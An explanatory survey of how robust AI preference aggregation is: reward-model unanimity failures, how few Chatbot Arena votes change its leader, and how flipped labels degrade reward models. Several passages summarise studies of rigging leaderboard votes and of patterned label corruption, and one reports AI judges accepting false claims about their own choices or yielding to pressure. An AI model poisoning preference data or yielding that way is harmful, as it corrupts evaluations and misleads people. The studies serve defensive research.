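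With so few rankings, a tiny change in the data can have a large effect. Suppose length is the only feature, and three annotators rank four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. The first ranks them from longest to shortest, the second from shortest to longest, and the third ranks them 200 > 300 > 400 > 100. For a single feature, the fitted weight has the same sign as the sum, over all comparisons, of the winner's length minus the loser's. The first two annotators' comparisons cancel out and the third's add up to +200, so the model scores longer answers higher, and its top two are the answers of 400 and 300 words. If the third annotator swaps the bottom two answers, the sum falls to −400 and the answers of 100 and 200 words replace both of the model's top two. With unrestricted scores, the answers of 200 and 300 words would be the top two before and after the swap.

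Ge and colleagues' main result concerns unanimity. They prove that a linear reward model can score one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second, and even though each annotator's own ranking fits some linear reward. This holds for Bradley–Terry and for the other common ways of fitting that use a convex loss. Their construction has six answers (Nasipuri and colleagues note an error in one of its vectors, which can be corrected), and Hollender and Kraiczy show that four are enough. An example of this kind has three annotators and two features:

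| Answer | Features | Annotators 1 and 2 | Annotator 3 | Wins | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (400, 200) | 1st | 4th | 6 | 0.868 |
| B | (200, 200) | 2nd | 3rd | 5 | 0.531 |
| C | (0, 0) | 4th | 2nd | 2 | 0 |
| D | (−2, 1) | 3rd | 1st | 5 | −0.002 |

Annotators 1 and 2 both give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3, while annotator 3 gives them weights of −1 and 0. All three annotators prefer D to C. The top three answers by Borda count are A, B and D, but the linear reward model selects A, B and C.

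This happens because C and D are almost identical, while A and B are far from both. Most comparisons are between distant answers, and the annotators disagree about all of those. The weights that best fit these comparisons favour the first feature, on which D is slightly worse than C. To rank D above C, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would worsen the fit on the other comparisons by more than it gained on this one. The mistake is tiny, since the model gives C a 50.06% chance of beating D. The original proof also relies on near-copies, so it shows that linear reward models can't guarantee unanimity, but not that they often make large mistakes.

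Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity, even if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. For linear rewards, under suitable assumptions, they restore unanimity by requiring that the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length. Even then, the model can contradict majorities that form a consistent ranking. The positive result describes an ideal dataset, but it suggests that developers could make progress by choosing more carefully which answers to compare.

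Another approach is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top. They give each place to the answer with the most head-to-head victories among those that a linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. Their method assumes that each annotator's ranking fits a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula, keeping the total deviation as small as possible. The deviations don't help score new answers, so a second version of the method also improves the linear part. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version contradicted unanimous or majority preferences about 16% less often than linear Bradley–Terry.

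A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can also fit separate weights for each annotator and then combine them. The usual method is to average them, but Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, point out that this can treat a minority badly. If 60% of people want one set of weights and 40% want the exact opposite, the average ranks everything as the majority would. Baharav and colleagues instead choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared angles to each person's weights. In this example, if the features of the answers are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting ranking agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also start from individual weights, but choose the model that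 brings people the greatest total benefit, if necessary with a limit on how much any group may lose.

### Label flips and adjacent swaps

Swapping two adjacent options in an annotator's ranking flips one label, but flipping one label can produce choices that fit no ranking. If an annotator with the ranking A > B > C flips only the choice between A and C, they now prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) studies such flips in elections under the name "microbribery", the reversal of single entries in a voter's table of pairwise preferences, which may contain cycles.

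For rules that use only the pairwise counts, such as k-Borda and k-Copeland, changing the result never takes more flips than swaps. Any series of swaps that changes the result is also a series of flips, and the result depends only on the counts, whether or not the ballots behind them are consistent. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) shows that instant-runoff voting is not a rule of this kind. In its example, a moderate Republican, M, and a more extreme Republican, R, run against a Democrat, D.

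| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37% | D > M > R |
| 3% | D > R > M |
| 32% | R > M > D |
| 28% | M > R > D |

M has the fewest first places, so it drops out and R wins. If the 3% in the second row move M above R, R still wins. If 3% from the third row do the same, R drops out instead and M wins. The pairwise counts are the same in both cases. Under a rule that depends on first places, a cyclic set of labels has no clear meaning, because no option in it comes first.

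Counting swaps is more useful if the annotators ranked several answers at once, because a mistake will probably exchange two neighbouring answers. If they judged each pair separately, counting flips is more useful, since they can easily get one pair wrong without changing the others.

Under k-Borda, the fewest flips are even easier to calculate than the fewest swaps. Suppose a selected answer *a* has g more wins than an answer *p* that wasn't selected. Flipping a label that prefers *a* to *p* takes a win from *a* and gives it to *p*, which closes the gap by two. Any other flip closes it by at most one. At least g/2 flips are therefore necessary, and g/2, rounded up, are enough if that many annotators prefer *a* to *p*. If only s annotators do, and s is smaller than that, *p* gains two points from each of their labels and the remaining g − 2s points take one flip each. The number of flips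 for the pair is therefore

$$\max\big(\lceil g/2 \rceil,\; g - s\big),$$

and the smallest such number over all pairs of a selected and an unselected answer is the fewest flips that change the selection. In the earlier elections with 100 voters and a gap of 40 points, 20 flips are enough whenever at least 20 voters prefer *a* to *p*, while the number of swaps ranged from 20 to 36.

The two counts differ because a flip can skip over the candidates that voters rank between *a* and *p*, while a swap can't.

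In *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, Döring and Peters (2024) count reversed comparisons the same way for single-winner elections. In one of their examples, ten voters compare four options, and the winner has 21 wins, five more than its closest rival. Reversing three comparisons between the two is enough to make the rival win.

Counting flips instead of swaps can also make a hard problem easy. The robustness radius of k-Copeland, which is measured in swaps, is NP-hard to compute. A flip, however, affects only one head-to-head contest. The 2008 study of microbribery proves that it is easy to tell whether a given number of flips can stop a single Copeland winner from winning.

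### What carries over exactly

Suppose the comparisons are complete and balanced, the set of answers is fixed and the scores are unrestricted. The greedy search for k-Borda then gives the exact robustness radius of the k best answers, and for labels given pair by pair, the formula above gives the fewest flips needed to change that set. The robustness level of k-Borda also carries over, so one wrong label can never force out more than one of the k answers. This is because a flip raises one answer's number of wins, lowers another's and leaves the rest unchanged, and the proof for k-Borda requires nothing more.

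The set of answers has to be fixed because Borda is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the five people who ranked red, green and blue also rank navy, each putting it directly below blue. Blue now has 11 wins, red 9, navy 6 and green 4, so blue has overtaken red although nobody has changed their mind about the original three colours. This can easily happen in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

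## How few human votes separate the top-ranked AI models?

Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public sample from Chatbot Arena, the website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers, changed the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues had to remove between 9 and 92 votes to change the top-ranked model on the other AI leaderboards they tested.

The Chatbot Arena sample came out in 2024 and covers 64 models. The top two are preview versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024, so the result doesn't describe the models that lead in late 2026. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports that the website had collected about two million votes by October 2024, so the sample is also only a small part of the data. If the gap between the top two were the same in the full data, changing the leader would take about 35 times as many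 votes, or 70 instead of two.

The top k models on a leaderboard are a committee, and each vote is a judgement about one pair of candidates. The website fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model. These scores would rank the models in Borda order if every pair were compared equally often, but some pairs are compared often and others hardly ever. A model's score therefore depends on which models it was compared with and how often it won, so the exact search for k-Borda does not apply.

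### Searching for the decisive votes

There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from the sample, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57. Huang and colleagues avoid trying them all by adapting a method from statistics, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, which estimates how far a result could move if the most influential data points were missing. It works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and note the top k models.
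2. List every pair of a model inside the top k and a model outside it. As with k-Borda, these k(M − k) pairs are enough, where M is the number of models. For the top five of 64 models, there are 295.
3. Start with the pair whose scores are closest. For each vote in the data, including votes on other models, estimate how much its removal would narrow the gap between the two.
4. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
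5. Fit the scores again without those votes. If the outsider is now ahead, stop. Otherwise go on to the next pair.

The whole search takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The estimates in the third step are approximate, but the new fit in the fifth step is exact. Anyone can check a reported change in the top k by removing the same votes and fitting the model again.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence because the estimates add up the votes' separate effects, and several votes can have a large effect together even if none seems important alone. Statisticians call this masking. The reported counts are therefore upper bounds, with no lower bounds like those for STV margins.

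### From basketball to chatbots

The table shows the fewest removals that Huang and colleagues found would change first place.

| Data | Comparisons | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
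| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The basketball data cover the 50 teams with the most games in the league's history, and the tennis data cover matches among ten leading players from 2020 to 2024. Close rankings at the top are not unique to AI or to anonymous internet voters. Rankings from AI judges were not consistently more or less robust than rankings from people.

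The number of votes that must be removed to change a committee depends on how close the models on either side of its boundary are, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with the committee's size. With the human votes from Chatbot Arena, it took removing 2 votes to change the top model, 29 to change the top three, 3 to change the top five and only 1 to change the top ten or the top twenty.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times for each dataset. The leader changed only in the human votes from Chatbot Arena, in 23 of the 100 trials. The top two models there were so close that even random removals often reversed their order. On Vision Arena, removing 300 random votes didn't change the leader, but removing 28 carefully chosen ones would. The table doesn't show this difference between the two datasets.

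### The two votes

In both decisive votes, GPT-4-0125-preview, the January model, lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. Another was a student looking for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview moves ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview, the November model. (Some passages of the paper have the two models the other way round, as does The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, but removing a model's losses can't make it fall behind.)

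Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which rated the answers in each pair as easy to tell apart and predicted that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answer both times. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

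Even if that is true, it isn't a good reason to delete the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a weak model will sometimes beat a strong one, and GPT-4-1106-preview presumably suffered upsets too. Removing only GPT-4-0125-preview's upsets would bias the ranking. The scores also don't depend on what the visitors asked, so GPT-4-0125-preview's losses to the same two opponents on any other questions would have had the same effect. It is better to treat the two votes as a measure of how small the lead was than as mistakes that decided the ranking.

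### Why was MT-bench harder to change?

MT-bench has 80 carefully designed questions, each with a follow-up, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the question design and the judges' expertise made its ranking more robust. They had to remove 92 votes to put Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4, and 110 to change the top five.

The percentages exaggerate the difference between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-bench compares only six models, so each takes part in a third of the comparisons, or about 1,100. The average model in the Chatbot Arena sample takes part in about 1,800. Most votes in that sample are about other models and have little to do with which model ranks first, but they count toward the total and so lower the percentage of votes removed.

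The difference between 92 votes and 2 is still large, but expert judges can't fully explain it, because changing the leader took 40 removals even when AI models judged MT-bench. The size of the lead could explain much of it. When Huang and colleagues took the leader's closest rival out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing first place required removing 38 votes. Without the four closest rivals, it required removing 63. The prompts and voters were the same, but the ranking was much more robust because the next model was further behind. Better questions may help by widening such gaps, but comparing the two leaderboards doesn't show how much they helped here.

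### Is flipping a vote worse than dropping it?

The label flips and adjacent swaps in the earlier sections reverse a judgement, whereas Huang and colleagues remove it. The effects are easy to compare because the fitted scores predict each model's total number of wins correctly. Suppose a model wins a comparison that it had a predicted chance p of winning. Removing the result takes away one actual win but only p predicted wins, leaving a shortfall of 1 − p. Flipping the result takes away one actual win while the prediction stays the same, so the shortfall is a full win. To first order, the scores θ then change by

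$$\Delta\theta_{\text{drop}} \approx -(1-p)\,H^{-1}x, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{flip}} \approx -H^{-1}x.$$

Here x has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros for every other model. The matrix H measures how much information the comparisons contain about the scores, so a single vote has less effect when there are more data. Dropping a vote and flipping it move the scores in the same direction, but flipping has 1/(1 − p) times the effect.

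| Winner's predicted chance | Effect of dropping | Effect of flipping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (an upset) | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 50% (an even match) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% (an expected win) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The votes that change the ranking most when dropped are therefore often upsets, such as the two losses by GPT-4-0125-preview. Flipping those two votes would have had only slightly more effect than dropping them. When two models have nearly equal scores, flipping a vote between them has about twice the effect of dropping it.

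*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a similar search to count both kinds of change on seven of the same datasets.

| Data | Drops found by Huang and colleagues | Drops found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 5 | 3 |
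| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The MT-bench and tennis results show the factor of two for even matches. The number of drops can also depend heavily on the search method. On WebDev Arena, the later search found a set of 179, though the earlier one had found a set of 18. The count of three flips for Chatbot Arena is probably also too high, since flipping the two decisive losses should have at least as much effect as dropping them.

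Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed entire models, as happens when a developer retires one. Removing the most influential model from Chatbot Arena's human votes eliminated 6.2% of the comparisons and changed the order of 28 of the other models, moving one of them ten places. On MT-bench, the order of the remaining models didn't change.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in the same Chatbot Arena sample, about 5,700, with random ones to simulate visitors who vote without caring about the answers. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. These shifts are moderate for that many random votes, and they occurred in the middle of the ranking, where many models have similar scores.

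Careless votes are hard to filter out because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and no time limit for rating answers to open-ended questions, and found very little agreement among them. They suggest asking voters for reasons or more detailed ratings. A website could also compare each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people tend to agree more about the models than about individual answers.

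Two other studies simulated deliberate manipulation, using about 1.7 million past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with Chatbot Arena's developers, estimates that it would take about 700 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 to move the fifth-placed model to first. Casting those 700 votes would require submitting about 45,000 prompts, because the website chooses models at random and the attacker's target rarely appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred added votes could improve a model's rank. Even votes on two other models can help, because all the scores are estimated together.

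The larger dataset and the formula for dropped votes both help explain why these numbers are so much higher than two. Adding a win has an effect of 1 − p, so another win for a strong model over a weak one changes little. An attacker is also limited to the pairs the website offers, whereas Huang and colleagues could choose the most influential votes from the entire dataset.

Chatbot Arena told the first group it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot protection, limits on the number of votes and checks for unusual voting patterns, and was adding logins and further tests to tell people from bots. According to the study, such measures make an attack much more expensive but can't rule it out. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradict the expected result. This reduced the gains from manipulation, but models still rose by about six places. Such a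 filter would also discard honest votes with unexpected results, exaggerating the differences between models.

### Is it enough to report a tie?

One response to the two-vote result is that the leaderboard should have called the top two models tied. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, does report uncertainty. At the time of the study, it used bootstrapping: it drew random samples of the votes, in which the same vote could be drawn more than once, and calculated the models' scores from each sample. The spread of a model's scores gave its confidence interval.

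On its page about the current ranking method, Arena explains that each model now has a single rank, based on its score, and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Suppose model A's interval runs from 1,452 to 1,472, B's from 1,440 to 1,460 and C's from 1,428 to 1,448. A could be first or second, B anything from first to third, and C second or third. For a committee of two, A is safe and the other seat is open between B and C. If the intervals are right, a spread shows which models are certainly in the top k, which are certainly out and which are too close to call. (Arena also treats models as tied if their spreads overlap. By that definition A and C are tied, although all of A's interval lies above C's.)

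Reporting a tie between the two GPT-4 models seems right. Randomly removing 1% of the votes overturns the lead almost a quarter of the time, so the lead isn't evidence that one model is better. The Decoder's report on the study includes no comment from Arena, but in 2025 LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered a different critique by saying that entering the same model twice gives scores within a reasonable confidence interval. That response addresses random variation but doesn't cover the effect of a few chosen votes.

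However, removing votes can also change which models are tied for first place. Huang and colleagues repeated their test with ranks based on bootstrap intervals, counting a change whenever a model joined or left the group in first place. This took 29 removals on Chatbot Arena, 125 on Vision Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena, all more than when they used scores alone. On Search Arena it took only 25, compared with 61 for scores alone. Some of these changes are minor, since an extra model in first place doesn't mean the old leader was wrongly ranked.

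Confidence intervals offer limited protection against deliberately chosen changes to votes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has n comparisons with equally strong opponents. It should win about half of them, and in 95% of samples the number of wins will be within about √n of that. Flipping one vote changes the number of wins by one, so about √n flips can move it from the middle of this range to the edge. That is 50 flips (2%) with 2,500 comparisons and 1,000 flips (0.1%) with a million. More votes narrow the confidence interval, but they also reduce the share of votes someone would have to change to move the model outside it.

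Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested this with a stricter criterion: the lower-ranked model must end up far enough ahead that the two intervals no longer overlap. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, meeting this criterion took dropping 19 votes or flipping 12, compared with dropping two or flipping one to change the order. Across the datasets, it took on average about 13 times as many changes as changing the order did.

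The intervals may also understate random variation. Bootstrapping individual votes treats them as independent, but Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the public data don't identify voters. In the extreme case where everyone casts ten votes that all reflect the same quirk, the data contain only a tenth as many independent judgements, and the intervals should be about three times as wide. The chance that at least one interval is wrong also grows with the number of models. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) corrects for this using a newer set of 140,000 Arena votes. The corrected range of ranks is the same as Arena's for about half the models and wider for the rest.

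## How many flipped labels does it take to change a reward model?

Four different outcomes can count as a change to a reward model:

- The order of a pair of answers: the model used to score A above B and now scores B higher.
- Accuracy: the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the annotator's choice the higher score.
- The reward difference: how far the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's, on average.
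- Behaviour: the answers that people get from a language model after the reward model has helped to select or train it.

The reward difference, the order of each pair and the accuracy don't always change together. If every score halves, the reward difference halves too, but the order and the accuracy stay the same. If 100 test pairs go from right to wrong and another 100 go from wrong to right, 200 pairs have changed order but the accuracy is the same.

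### From 16,000 to 80,000 flips

Wu measured all four outcomes on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which annotators chose the better of two answers. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu flipped a random share of the training labels, left the test labels unchanged, and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The table shows the results for DeBERTa, averaged over five training runs.

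| Labels flipped | Number of labels | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,080 | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 48,240 | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 80,400 | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, about 970 test pairs changed order, but the model got only about 77 fewer right. Roughly 520 pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 445 from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points also disagree about close pairs. Still, a developer who checks only accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes.

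The reward difference fell much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the difference halves when 16.3% of the labels (about 26,200) are flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% (about 52,400) for the larger one.

A short calculation shows why accuracy holds up. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and someone then flips a random share s of all labels. The probability that a label favours A becomes

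$$p_s = \tfrac12 + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, random flips would never change which answer in a pair scores higher, as long as s is below one half. They would only pull the scores together. About 15% flips would halve a score difference of three points, about 23% would halve a difference of one point, and no difference would need more than 25% to halve. The smaller model's 16.3% fits this range. The larger model's 32.6% is above it, so it must also reflect how that model learns from limited data. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, but two models with different designs are too few to establish a trend.

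A smaller reward difference can be harmless. The last step of training balances the scores against a penalty for straying from the language model's original behaviour. If all the differences shrink by half, a developer can restore the balance by halving the penalty, but adjusting the penalty can't undo changes in the order of the scores.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced by random labels and 75.7% with half replaced. A random label matches the original about half the time, so roughly 12.5% and 25% of the labels were flipped. Accuracy fell more than in Wu's experiment at similar flip rates, perhaps because errors in Wu's HH-RLHF test labels hide part of the damage.

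### Flips that follow a pattern

These figures are averages for random flips, like the thresholds for random swaps in elections. They are not a robustness radius, and a much smaller set of well-chosen flips might do the same damage.

Wu also tried two ways of choosing which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward differences nearly destroyed what both models had learned, and the smaller model changed the order of 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as after flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the pairs with the largest differences left the reward difference largely intact and changed the order of 23% of the test pairs.

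Wu explains this surprising result by saying that close pairs contribute most to learning, because the model is least certain about them. But when a clear pair's label is flipped, the model gets that pair badly wrong, and training adjusts the model most in response to such errors. In a simple Bradley–Terry model, flipping the clear pairs should therefore do more harm. Until somebody repeats the experiment on other data, the safer conclusion is that the percentage of flips doesn't determine the damage by itself.

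Flips that depend on length support that conclusion. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model still scores answers implicitly, by how much more likely training has made each one, so its accuracy can be measured in the same way. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0% with 40% random flips. When the flips favoured shorter answers, 20% lowered it to 54.3%, because the model can learn a consistent bias, whereas random errors largely cancel out.

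Anyone who corrupted labels deliberately could exploit such patterns, so the percentages for random flips offer no assurance against an attack.

### From scores to behaviour

To test whether flipped labels lead to worse answers, Wu used best-of-N selection. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. For values of N between 1 and 64, Wu selected the answer that each reward model scored highest among N answers, then graded it with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The selection depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, so shrinking them all equally would not change the result.

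With unaltered labels, selection improved the grade by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and was gone at 50%. Every reward model's own score for its picks still rose with N, because the maximum of more scores is usually higher even if the scores don't track quality. A developer who watched only that score would think the picks were steadily improving. The grader was itself a reward model, so the test measures how far the picks depart from that model's preferences, not from people's.

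Flipping 10% of the training labels visibly worsens a language model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, some with flipped labels, and compared its answers with those of the same model trained on unaltered labels. A separate reward model scored the answers, with 50% meaning that the two models were equally good. The score fell to 45.9% when 10% of the labels (1,985) were flipped, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a 2024 finding of a much larger effect, in which 10% more flips reduced the win rate by 30%.

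Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. One way of choosing these judgements gave the highest accuracy, about eight points above the nearest standard method, but another gave better answers despite lower accuracy. They explain that a model can become more accurate on weak preferences while becoming less accurate on strong ones, where mistakes matter more.

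The effect is similar when the labels are answers to maths problems instead of preferences. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of errors. Performance was already measurably worse when 20–30% of the labels were wrong.

### How many labels are wrong to begin with?

Developers rarely know which labels are wrong, but they can measure how often two judgements of the same pair agree. If each judgement independently departs from a shared right answer with probability e, two of them agree with probability

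$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

| Who judged the same pair | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts comparing research reports | 71.4% | 17% |
| The same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 20% |
| HH-RLHF's researchers and annotators | 63% | 25% |
| Wu's participants and the HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 33% |

The experts' figure comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Lv, Zhou and colleagues removed the weak reports, which made the choices hard, and then had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long reports. If the experts' errors are independent, a majority vote of three would reduce the error rate from 17% to about 8%.

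Two people may disagree only because their tastes differ. Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then did so again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), the rate we would expect if each choice had an independent 20% chance of being wrong. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some people may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, in which case 20% overstates the error rate.

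People were somewhat more consistent in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. Some of these departures may have been people changing their minds after thinking about it, rather than errors.

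Reported agreement is much higher for other datasets, but selecting which ratings to keep can account for part of that. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five annotators rated each answer, and the developers kept the ratings of the three who agreed most. This selection and further quality checks raised agreement about helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 on the same kind of measure. Neither number can be converted directly into a share of wrong labels.

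The error rates in the table are close to the levels at which Wu's reward differences halved, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF, which already contained errors. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10–15%, lower than the 25% in the table. If it were 25%, then by the earlier formula the existing errors alone would have removed at least half of the reward difference that perfect labels would produce. The next halving would come at a total error rate of about 33% for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one.

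Errors in the test labels also make accuracy look more stable than it is. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that loses two points of true accuracy loses only one point on the test.

All this assumes that errors are independent, and often they are not. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They report that the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction instead of cancelling out.

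### Why 91% is not an error rate

Wu includes an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. In four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

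The experiment measures how often people miss an error after it has been made. Its 91% failure rate doesn't show that any labels are wrong in ordinary annotation, because the software made the swaps after participants had chosen. Annotators also make errors themselves when they misread an answer, click the wrong button or have no settled view, but the experiment doesn't measure how often. If 2% of labels were recorded incorrectly and every annotator reviewed their own, a failure rate of 91% would leave 1.8% wrong.

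The participants' explanations suggest that the failures differed. In 21% of the trials, the explanation fitted the swapped answer, so the participant seems to have accepted it. In 34.5% it fitted the answer they had actually chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. The page showed only one answer, whereas professional labelling tools often show both, which should make a swap easier to spot.

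Large recording errors do happen. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose ratings come from AI models. The bug went unnoticed for months, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

AI judges don't reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4–33% of trials. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it in 1.5% of trials, but this rose to 51.7% when the conversation included its choice without its reasons. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in more than 90% of the time.

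### Training that allows for flips

Most methods for training on unreliable labels start from the same equation. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, and the label has a probability ε of being flipped, the chance of seeing that label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

The methods differ in where ε comes from and how they use it. cDPO and rDPO, two noise-corrected versions of DPO, use one value for the whole dataset. FA-DPO, by Xu and colleagues, instead estimates ε for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them. The table shows how hard each method pushes the model toward the recorded choice when ε is 20%.

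| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Standard DPO updates the model most strongly when the model's preference contradicts the label, which is also when the label is most likely to be wrong. cDPO subtracts a constant from the weight of every update and rDPO adds a constant, so neither adjusts for how likely a particular label is to be wrong. FA-DPO largely ignores labels that the model's preference strongly contradicts. If ε for a pair rises above 50%, FA-DPO trains the model toward the opposite choice.

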